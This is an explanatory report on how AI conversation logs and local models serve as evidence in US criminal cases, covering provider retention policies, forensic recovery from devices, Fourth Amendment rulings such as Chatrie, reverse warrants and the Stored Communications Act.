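# AI conversation logs and local AI models as criminal evidence

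## What records an AI conversation leaves, and which legal rules apply to them

A conversation log records what a person typed to an AI system and what the system replied, usually with times and account details. Investigators in the United States have sought or used such logs in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

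Where the log is stored depends on the kind of system. A hosted AI system, also called cloud AI, runs on a company's servers, and people reach it over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A local model runs on the user's own computer or phone. Local use depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and on free programs that load those parameters and provide a chat window. The two kinds of system can look almost identical to the user, but the difference matters to an investigator because a company that hosts a conversation can hand over a copy without the user's help, while no company holds a copy of a purely local one.

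### A prompt sent to a hosted system

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI already holds details of their account. Its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. With the question, OpenAI also receives the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, the browser type, and the device's name and identifiers, and it works out a rough location from the IP address. These details can matter as much as the text, since a log proves little against anyone until the prosecution shows who was typing.

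The text of an AI conversation goes into the user's account on the company's servers. How long it stays there depends on the company and the setting. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat remains until the user deletes it. The chat then disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company may also keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days. If the user saved a file separately, it remains after the chat is deleted.

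Anthropic, which makes Claude, also allows itself 30 days to erase a chat the user has deleted, but its *How long do you store my data?* sets much longer periods for some material. If automated safety systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If the user lets Anthropic train on the chats, it may keep a copy without identifying details for five years. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google automatically deletes chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If the user turns off saving, Google keeps chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

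These periods are defaults, and each company reserves the right to keep data longer for legal reasons. OpenAI did so in 2025, when a court order in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* overrode its usual deletion schedule. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the company had confirmed it was preserving temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Ordinarily, a police request that arrives a week after deletion may still find the conversation, but one that arrives two months later usually will not, unless the company had a separate reason to keep it.

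Business customers have different terms. Many of them reach a model through an API, which lets one piece of software send prompts directly to another. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and replies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API, with exceptions. Some organisations have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing once it has answered. Anthropic has limited that option by requiring, since 9 June 2026, 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When a customer reaches those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The company that built the model may therefore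 be the wrong one to serve with a warrant. An employer may also have access to conversations, since OpenAI allows the administrators of a business account to read its users' content.

Laptops and phones keep a patchier record of the conversation. Browsers typically store times, conversation identifiers and login tokens but not the full text, according to The Digital Forensics Podcast, a practitioner's summary rather than a test. What apps store varies by app and over time. An examiner at Dakota State University (DSU, 2023) found ChatGPT conversations in readable files on an iPhone, but after the examiner removed the app, only a database entry with its name remained. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* says that files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud, not on the computer. *Ex Machina* (2026), a study of six AI companion apps, recovered plain-text conversation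 logs by combining extraction from devices with interception of network traffic.

In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what a hosted system leaves on a user's computer. They posed as a suspect on a single Windows computer, asked ChatGPT to write an email from an invented bank, and then copied the computer's working memory. The email's text was in memory and remained there after they removed the app, as long as nobody restarted the computer. Even after removal and a power-off, the Windows registry, a database of system settings, showed that the app had been present. A network capture showed contact with ChatGPT's servers, but only because the capture was already running at the time. The clearest chat history came from the export file that ChatGPT offers its users, which comes from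 OpenAI's servers.

### The same prompt sent to a local model

If the same person runs a model at home, only getting the model has to involve an outsider. People usually download one from a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts model files. After that, the prompts can stay on the person's computer, with no account, no payment record and no company deciding how long to keep the conversation.

Whether the conversation is written down at all depends on the program. A language model has no memory of its own between messages. The chat program keeps the history and feeds it back to the model each time, as Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, explain, so any record is likely to sit with the chat program. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, compared three popular tools on Windows and Linux and found three different habits:

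- LM Studio, a desktop app with a graphical chat window, saves each session as a file with both sides of the conversation, the times and the name of the model. The file stays until the user deletes it.
- Ollama saves the prompts that a user types at its command line, but not the replies. Prompts that reach it from another program do not appear in that file.
- llama.cpp, the bare engine on which the other two rely, saves no prompts to disk when the user chats with it interactively.

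Phone apps can leave just as few records. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues examined an Android app called IRIS. The app writes no chats to storage, but traces stay in working memory while it is running. Examiners call such recoverable traces artifacts, and experiments have measured how many survive when a user tries to delete them.

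Local models can therefore leave records. A careless LM Studio user may have a fuller and longer-lasting log on their laptop than a ChatGPT user who deletes chats every week. But the local log is weaker evidence of the user's identity. It shows that someone used a particular profile on a particular computer. Without a billing record or login history, the prosecution has to prove who that was from the device and its surroundings.

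### Mixed cases

Many real uses fall between the two. The most common hybrid is probably a hosted chat that can also be read on a device, because the user exported it or because the app displays the account's history. Police can then get the chat from either the provider or the device. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers a passcode and consent, so they read the ChatGPT conversations on the phone without having to approach OpenAI.

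A second hybrid stores conversations locally but uses a remote model. Chatbox and similar programs look like local AI, but they send each prompt to a hosted model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. The full history is stored on the user's computer. Jeong and colleagues conclude that searching the cloud for such conversations is generally not effective because the provider typically does not keep the context. That conclusion is too strong for the first month, since OpenAI logs API use for up to 30 days by default. Investigators who find the API key on the disk can also take it to the provider and ask for any data still on its servers.

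Some local models call online tools. If a model on a laptop runs a web search, the search company receives the query but not the conversation that prompted it. An automatic backup can do more damage to the user's privacy, because it may copy the whole history file, which otherwise only the user would hold, to a storage company. Checking who holds a copy of each record is therefore safer than relying on whether the AI was local.

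### Four legal questions

Any of these records raises four separate questions in an American criminal case, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

**May the government get the record?** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A search happens when the government physically intrudes on a protected place to obtain information, or when it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Officers ordinarily need a search warrant first, which is a judge's order naming what they may search and take. The judge may issue it only on probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. A subpoena, which demands documents or testimony, does not require probable cause.

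Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no protected expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else, such as a bank. Read broadly, the doctrine would cover every prompt typed into a hosted system such as ChatGPT. The Supreme Court has limited it for some digital records, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided how it applies to chatbot histories. Separately, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to use legal process to compel disclosure from certain providers, ranging from a subpoena to a warrant depending on the data. When police have a conversation but no suspect, they may seek a reverse warrant to have the company identify users who match a description.

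None of this restrains a company that reads its users' chats on its own initiative and reports one to the police, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. This is called the private search doctrine. When a file exists only on a laptop, there is no third party for the doctrine to apply to, and the dispute is about access to the device.

**May the government force the user to help?** The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. It does not protect the words of a chat that the user typed freely. It can protect testimonial acts, which communicate a fact from the person's mind. Handing over a file may be one, since this admits that the file exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. This is the act-of-production doctrine, and it has an exception, called the foregone conclusion, for cases where the government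 already knows what the act would reveal. The question matters most for local models, because an encrypted laptop may hold the only copy of the chat and the suspect may be the only person who knows the passcode. With a hosted system, the government can often get the chat from the provider instead.

**Is the record privileged?** A privilege protects some communications from disclosure even when they are relevant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. A related rule gives qualified protection to work product, the material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. People ask chatbots for legal advice, but a chatbot is not a lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new "AI privilege".

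Before a jury can see a conversation log, the prosecution must show that it is relevant and that it is what the prosecution says it is, which is called authentication. The defence may also ask for suppression, an order that excludes evidence the police obtained unlawfully. Artifacts from a disk usually need an expert to explain them. Murtuza points to the *Daubert* standard, the federal test for expert evidence, under which a judge considers whether a method is testable, has a known error rate, and has been reviewed and accepted by other specialists. Forensic work on AI programs is only a few years old, so an examiner could struggle to meet some of these criteria.

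### How much each kind of source can show

The legal sources on these questions differ widely in authority. When the Supreme Court decides what the Constitution means, every other court must follow. Statutes are also binding, although courts may disagree about whether a law from 1986 covers a product from 2022. A trial judge's ruling settles the dispute between the parties, but other judges may either find it persuasive or ignore it. Few disputes about AI logs have reached the higher courts, so much of what lawyers currently say about them rests on trial judges' rulings.

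In criminal case files, affidavits and charging documents show what investigators asked for and what companies supplied, often in detail that no judgment contains. However, these documents give only the government's account. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, for instance, the government alleges that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Case files are also a skewed sample, because they are unlikely to mention AI conversations when a search found none.

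Experiments so far have shown what an examiner can recover under favorable conditions. Murtuza used freshly installed virtual machines and assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk. Kankanamge and colleagues also left encryption out. Xu and colleagues assumed that police seize the phone while the AI app is still running, which must be rare. These results are best read as an upper limit on what the same methods would recover in an ordinary investigation.

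Company policies and usage figures are the sources least directly connected to court cases. A retention policy records what a company says it does by default. Download counts and surveys can show whether people are adopting local models, but a download does not show why someone chose the model. They may have chosen it because it is free or works offline, without thinking about the police.

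## Constitutional rulings on records held by companies

The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided a case about a chatbot, so lawyers who argue over ChatGPT logs have to reason from cases about phone calls, bank records, emails and the movements of mobile phones. The most important of these is *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, in which six of the nine justices agreed that the police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a person's phone-location history from Google. If the same applies to conversation logs, the police will generally need a warrant to get them from OpenAI or Anthropic. If it doesn't, the Constitution will protect the logs about as little as it protects bank statements, and only statutes will limit police access.

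### From phone calls to phone locations

For decades the Supreme Court treated surveillance as a search only if officers physically intruded on someone's property, so a wiretap on a line outside a house did not count. The Court dropped that requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a phone booth. Justice Harlan's concurrence supplied the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test that later courts adopted. Katz was protected even though his words had travelled over a phone company's wires.

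Two decisions in the 1970s, which established the third-party doctrine, then took many business records outside the test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers that a subscriber dials. The records in *Smith* were limited, though, since a list of dialled numbers shows whom a person called but not what they said.

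In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of emails stored with a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to make the provider hand them over. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), by the practising lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski, treats *Warshak* as the main authority for protecting prompts, because a prompt is also something a user wrote and left with a company. But *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, and the Supreme Court has never decided a case about stored email.

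In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. These records show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of them was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and because the suspect had not really "shared" them, since a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. The majority called the ruling narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* standing and did not say whether obtaining fewer than seven days of data would also be a search.

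### The *Chatrie* decision

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a mobile phone beforehand, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a chosen area at a chosen time. This one ordered Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the credit union. Google could comply because its optional Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

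The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave the police the locations, without names, of the 19 users whose phones its records placed inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of each user's movements, both inside and outside the circle. The police then cut the list to three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

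Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that this was a search. She rejected the third-party doctrine for the same two reasons as the Court in *Carpenter*, and found that both applied at least as well. Location History was more revealing because it logged a phone about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users had not shared the data in the ordinary sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it", since Google received it as part of how services on a phone work.

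The government replied that Location History was an optional extra, which only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned many of them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, while the prompt omitted how often the service would record them. Her second, much broader answer was that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email through Gmail or adding a calendar entry, involves some choice to turn on a service, and she thought it unworkable to grant protection app by app.

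Kagan wrote that people use Location History as a personal journal, which makes it like emails, documents, photographs and calendars. Users reasonably regard these as their own even when Google stores them. This brief comparison may matter more to AI users than anything the opinion says about maps. The Court did not need to decide anything about emails or documents to settle the case, so the remark does not strictly bind lower courts, but they would still need a good reason to disregard it.

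The government also argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. Kagan rejected any exception for short periods, reasoning that a two-hour limit hardly restrains officers who can choose which two hours they want from a complete record. If that reasoning extends to chatbots, the police could not avoid the warrant requirement by asking OpenAI for a single conversation instead of a year of them.

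The justices sent two questions back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The first was whether the warrant was valid, meaning whether each of its three steps was supported by probable cause and described narrowly enough what the police could take. The second was whether the prosecution could use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, because the officers had acted in good faith. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful rather than send that question back, because the officers chose whom to look at more closely without returning to a judge. The officers had at first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

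In July 2025, before the Court ruled, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence requests for that data. The police can still search a particular phone, but they need to know whose phone to search. Switching from ChatGPT to a local model has much the same effect, because new conversations are kept on the user's device instead of a company's servers.

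### Does the reasoning cover a conversation log?

The first of Kagan's two reasons provides a strong argument for protecting conversation logs. Location data may show that someone visited a clinic, but a prompt may reveal why they went and what they fear. Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that a prompt is often a whole paragraph in which a person reasons aloud and discloses motive and state of mind, and that investigators value the logs for this reason. A log also resembles the personal journal that Kagan described, since users return to old chats, continue them and delete them. Asking a chatbot a question is also now an ordinary use of a phone. Before *Chatrie*, lawyers on a panel that Perkins Coie summarised argued from *Carpenter* alone that chatbot users have a reasonable expectation of privacy.

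There are several objections, and they are not equally good.

Justice Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* built on earlier rulings about tracking people's movements, and its formal holding covers only location records. In dissent, Justice Alito listed Google search history, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments as information that still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine" and that the holding does not appear to disturb. Suarez and Mieczkowski accept this limit. They tell defence lawyers to rely on *Warshak* for the content of prompts and to use *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user gave up their privacy by sharing. But the limit is not a reason to give a person's written thoughts less protection than their movements. Kagan argued that location data was like emails and documents, her familiar examples of private material, and that comparison would make little sense if the emails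 themselves were unprotected.

Kagan's broader answer to the objection that use is voluntary also applies to chatbots, because it covers any service that people choose to use on a phone. Part of her answer does not apply, since people generally seek out ChatGPT and no phone warns its owner that it will malfunction without it. She tied her answer to phones, but many people use chatbots on a desktop computer, so the government could argue that those conversations fall outside the ruling. It would then have to defend a rule that protects an account when it is used on a phone but not when it is used on a laptop.

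The hardest objection to answer is that the user deliberately told the company. A phone reports its location without its owner doing anything, but a person writes a prompt and sends it to the company's system to get a reply. In that sense, they do want a third party to "use" it. An email provider only carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot prompt isn't addressed to anyone else. The government can therefore argue that the company is the recipient, and under older cases the recipient of a message is free to repeat it to the police.

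The best reply is that a chatbot is a tool, not a confidant. A person who writes a diary in Google Docs also sends every word to Google's computers, which store it, index it and correct its spelling, and Kagan listed documents among the things that users reasonably treat as their own. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which litigated the case, makes this argument in its member advisory, *Chatrie v. United States*, which distinguishes intending to share information from merely having a technology company process it. Courts may well accept the distinction, but human review complicates it. In *Miller* it mattered that bank employees saw the cheques in the ordinary course of business, and AI companies have staff or contractors read some conversations.

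AI companies tell users in their privacy policies that they may disclose conversations. In a civil privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented to terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Prosecutors will no doubt quote that argument. However, Alito made the same point about Google, which had told users that it could share their location with law enforcement, and he did not persuade the majority. A Manhattan judge found in February 2026 that a defendant could not expect confidentiality in his conversations with Claude, but that ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which has stricter requirements.

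### Ownership and control

A future majority might adopt one of two other approaches, which lead to different results for AI logs.

Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but would discard the *Katz* test. He would instead ask whether the records were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the words in the Fourth Amendment, and then whether the government had searched them. He thought Location History was Chatrie's property and remained so when Google stored it, just as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys. Google's terms called it the user's information, Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property.

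Much of Gorsuch's approach fits a ChatGPT account, whose owner can also export and delete conversations. It fits less well when the company keeps copies the user cannot delete, such as the flagged chats that Anthropic may hold for two years. Gorsuch did not require complete ownership, so these copies might still qualify. But his approach gives weight to the terms of service, so a company could weaken its users' constitutional claims by rewriting them.

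The Stanford law professor Orin Kerr (2026) argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that contracts can neither create nor extinguish Fourth Amendment rights, and that property law is the wrong guide to those rights. He reads *Katz* as a way to find the modern equivalent of breaking into a house or opening a sealed letter. Kerr offered two ways to qualify for protection and concluded that Chatrie probably met neither.

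One route to constitutional protection is the virtual private locker. People who store their own files with an internet company keep their rights in the contents, as they would with a rented storage locker. Kerr cited *Warshak* and a 2025 Fifth Circuit decision on files in a Dropbox account. This protection depends on the user's control over what goes in. Location History probably failed because Google generated the records and users could apparently only delete them. The other route is *Carpenter*, which Kerr would confine to data that people cannot avoid producing. On his reading, it does not protect someone who chooses to turn on a service.

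The Court rejected Kerr's reading of *Carpenter*, but the idea of an account as a locker is still useful, and a conversation log has a stronger claim to protection under it than Location History did. The user writes the prompts, uploads the files and decides what to keep. The replies are less clearly the user's, since the company's model generates them, but an email account is generally understood to protect the messages its owner receives as well as those they send. A judge who agreed with Kerr that Chatrie should have lost could therefore still protect a ChatGPT user, if the judge saw the account as a place to store things rather than as a letter to OpenAI.

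Alito's dissent leaves less room for protecting records held by companies. He argued that orders to produce documents were not searches for the first century of the Fourth Amendment, and that *Miller* settled the matter even under modern law. In his view, Google, like the bank in that case, was a party to a business relationship and used the data for its own purposes, including advertising. He also distinguished the files from the facts in them, because Google had given the police a spreadsheet summarising where people had been, and nobody owns historical facts. That argument would not help the government with a typical request for chats, where it wants the person's exact words.

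His strongest criticism is that the majority never explained where the third-party doctrine now stops. Card payments can show which doctors a person sees and which causes they support, and cards are hard to live without, yet *Miller* is still good law. Gorsuch made a similar complaint and asked whether the majority was giving the doctrine a "quiet burial". The uncertainty is greatest for transaction records. Conversation logs are much closer to the examples that the majority treated as private.

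On balance, courts that follow the reasoning in *Chatrie* should treat a demand for the content of a chatbot conversation as a search. A demand for account information is probably not a search. The account holder's name and IP addresses look more like the records in *Smith v. Maryland*, and Kerr regards basic account information as unprotected. The police may therefore be able to learn that someone has a ChatGPT account without meeting the constitutional standard for reading what they wrote in it.

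No court appears to have ruled on how this applies to chatbot logs since June 2026. The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court told the Eleventh Circuit and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals to reconsider two earlier decisions, but both concerned geofences (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). Unpublished trial-court orders are hard to trace, so an early ruling on chatbots could have gone unnoticed.

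One reason courts have been silent on whether the Constitution requires a warrant for chatbot content is that investigators have generally obtained one, for statutory as well as constitutional reasons. A defendant then gains little by proving that the police needed a warrant, and instead disputes whether it was supported by probable cause and whether it was too broad. In a Manhattan fraud case in June 2026, for example, the judge refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the defendant's ChatGPT records, leaving him to claim privilege over particular items later.

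### Warrants for everyone who typed a given prompt

Most requests for AI logs seek the records of a suspect, but a reverse warrant requires the company to identify whoever typed particular words. The closest precedents involve keyword warrants, which require Google to identify people who searched for a particular phrase. Two state supreme courts have reached conflicting conclusions about keyword warrants.

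The Colorado case began with a house fire in Denver that killed five people. Investigators had no suspects, but they persuaded a judge that the arsonists had probably looked up the address first. The resulting warrant covered Google searches for that address in the 15 days before the fire. According to Quimbee's *People v. Seymour*, Google's response included five IP addresses in Colorado, one of which led to Gavin Seymour.

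In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023), a majority of the Colorado Supreme Court found the warrant specific enough about what the police could search and take. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because the police had no probable cause against any individual user. The court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution. It also held that copying Seymour's history was a seizure under both the state and federal constitutions, as ABA Journal's *Standing by in case of 'dystopian problems'* reported. In a dissent quoted by the Denver Gazette, Justice Márquez objected that the police had rummaged through the search histories of a billion people.

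Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). Police investigating a rape had a warrant for every Google search for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. TechSpot reported that John Kurtz had searched for the address twice, hours before the attack. The lead opinion held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected internet searches. The legal reporter David Kim explained in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)* that, under the opinion's reasoning, the third-party doctrine applies because using the internet is voluntary in a way that carrying a phone is not.

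Fewer than a majority of the justices took this view, although headlines presented it as the ruling of the whole court. Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Concurring Opinion*, agreed only with the result, and Justice Donohue (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, would have held that people who use Google's search engine do have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Six months later, Kagan rejected the lead opinion's reasoning that protection depends on whether a person could have done without a particular service. The NACDL now urges defence lawyers to challenge rulings of this kind. In its advisory, it argues that the same rule should apply to AI prompts, which it considers not materially different from search terms.

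The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a geofence case, suggests that no warrant can authorise a search for a prompt, if that counts as a search in the constitutional sense. The court held that a warrant requiring Google to search its entire location database, with no particular user in mind, was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit. Every reverse warrant for prompts would have the same flaw, since the company has to check all its users' conversations to find the matching ones.

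Kerr thinks this is wrong. He argues that a computer checking millions of records has not searched the ones that don't match, because no human learns anything from them. He compares it to a drug-sniffing dog that walks past a suitcase without reacting. He also cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs that might identify protesters, although the police did not yet know whom they were looking for. On his view, a reverse warrant is lawful if it is narrow enough, which for a geofence means tight limits on time and area.

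Kerr has the stronger argument when the request is for an exact phrase. But his argument depends on the filter being what he calls "dumb", meaning that it only checks whether the text matches. Few people phrase a question to a chatbot in exactly the same way, so a useful request would often have to be based on meaning, such as a request for everyone who asked how to poison a spouse. The company would then have to run software that interprets each conversation and judges whether it qualifies. The results would include novelists, worried relatives and people whose questions only looked similar. After a search like that, it is much harder to say that the conversations went unread.

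Whether courts uphold a warrant for chatbot records will therefore probably depend heavily on how the request is worded. In 2025 federal investigators in Maine obtained a warrant for records on the ChatGPT user who had typed two unusual prompts, which the suspect had already described to an undercover agent. The Congressional Research Service treats this as possibly the first federal reverse warrant for a chatbot, while Suarez and Mieczkowski class it as an ordinary targeted request. Either label is defensible, because the description could hardly fit more than one person. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit would probably uphold a warrant like this, and even courts within it might.

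A request for everyone who mentioned a victim's address in the days before a crime is closer to *Seymour* and *Kurtz*, and it is uncertain whether courts would uphold it. The police would need some reason to think that the offender had used a chatbot, and that company's in particular, which may be difficult to show. A former Google official who had helped to design its geofence policy told Kerr that geofence warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets", and Kerr noted that a low success rate could itself be an argument against probable cause. Jackson's concurrence suggests that if the company's first answer lists many users, officers should also have to return to a judge before they read anyone's conversations.

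A request for the records of everyone who asked about explosives in the past year should fail under any of these approaches. It would also raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to read and inquire along with freedom of speech. For this reason, the Colorado court held that a warrant for search history must meet a standard of "scrupulous exactitude". Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that this reasoning applies more strongly to prompts, which contain more of a person's own expression.

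### Why the evidence usually comes in anyway

Colorado's highest court agreed with Seymour that he had a privacy interest in his searches, but the prosecution could still use them against him because of the good-faith exception. That exception makes most of the arguments above less useful to an individual defendant than they appear.

Courts suppress evidence mainly to deter police misconduct. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that there is little to deter when officers go to a judge, get a warrant and reasonably rely on it, even if the judge should have refused. Evidence from a defective warrant is therefore admissible unless the case falls into one of four categories, which Alito listed in his *Chatrie* dissent:

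- the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false;
- the judge merely rubber-stamped the application;
- the application contained almost no supporting facts;
- the warrant was so obviously deficient that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

Cases involving new technology rarely fit any of these. An officer can hardly be unreasonable for thinking that a type of warrant is lawful when judges disagree about it. The Colorado court relied on the fact that, when the police obtained the warrant, no court had yet recognised a constitutional privacy interest in search history. In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence. The judges of the full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, but a majority thought that good faith made the evidence admissible either way.

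Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence suppressed at "virtually zero" and accused the majority of giving an advisory opinion. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith, and that *Leon* allows courts to settle the constitutional question first to guide the police. Chatrie wants the courts to exclude the evidence that the location data led to, which may include a gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank's teller, and his confession.

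The defendants in *Warshak*, *Carpenter* and the Fifth Circuit's *Smith* all established that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment, but the appeals courts let the evidence stand because the officers had acted in good faith. The first defendant to win a ruling that ChatGPT logs are constitutionally private would probably get the same result. Later defendants would benefit, because officers who ignore a clear ruling can no longer say that they reasonably misunderstood the law.

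Suppression does even less for people whose records the police collect but who are never charged, because they have no trial at which to ask for it. At the second step in *Chatrie*, the police examined the movements of nine people, three of whom had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. A defendant cannot object on their behalf, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A broad warrant for prompts would put many more people in that position, and the police would read their conversations.

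## The statute that governs police requests to AI providers

American police usually request a suspect's chats from an AI company under the Stored Communications Act. Congress passed the Act in 1986, as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, because companies had begun to store other people's messages and files. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee responsible feared that such data might have "no constitutional privacy protection" once a third party controlled it. Section 2702 therefore limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 lists the legal process the government must use to compel disclosure. Congress wrote both sections for email and rented computer time, and lawyers now have to apply them to chatbots.

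### Providers, content and legal process

The Act applies to two kinds of company. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public on its own computers. In 1986, this often meant running payroll for a business that had no mainframe. Many companies today are both.

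The Act also separates content from other records. Content is information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A question about how to start a fire would be content, while the time at which the user logged in would not. Section 2703, which the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out, generally demands more of the government when the data is more revealing:

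| Data | Example at an AI company | Minimum legal process |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber information | Name, login times, IP address, means of payment | Subpoena |
| Other non-content records | Which features the user turned on | Court order |
| Content in "electronic storage" at an electronic communication service for 180 days or less | A recent chat, on a broad reading of the Act | Warrant |
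| Older content, or content at a remote computing service | An old chat or, on a narrow reading, any chat | Warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |

To get the court order, investigators must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing investigation. That is easier than showing probable cause. The police in *Carpenter* used such an order to get the suspect's cell-site records.

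As the table's last row shows, the statute's text alone would let an agent get a seven-month-old conversation with a subpoena and notice to the user, and section 2705 allows the government to postpone the notice. The Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that the Constitution forbids obtaining email this way, and large providers have since required a warrant for content as standard practice. Microsoft, for example, requires a warrant for content and a subpoena for other data.

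### Whether the definitions fit a chatbot

Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that the Act already covers prompts. Both are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado directed law enforcement and information security at Google for 13 years. They argue that an electronic communication under the Act does not need a human recipient, so a prompt sent for a machine to process qualifies, as does a file someone uploads for their own use. In a passage that Stanford lecture slides reproduce, they add that Congress knew people would value digital services partly for storing and processing their own data.

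The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, supports this with two decades of cases about websites. Courts have readily treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have disagreed more about what counts as content, but search queries and information typed into web forms have qualified. She concludes that prompts and replies are content, and that AI companies belong to at least one of the Act's two categories.

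The federal government appears to agree. The agent who sought the Maine warrant for ChatGPT records cited the parts of section 2703 that cover both kinds of provider. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, though she admits the agent may have reused a template for email warrants.

One stronger objection than the missing human recipient is that the Act protects content at a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access it to provide other services. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and it uses chats flagged for safety review even if they do, according to a copy of its privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies. A court could decide that training serves a separate purpose, and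 a chat's protection under the Act might then depend on a privacy setting. Anthropic could reply that improving the model is part of the processing it sells, but that seems strained when the chat trains a future model that the user may never use.

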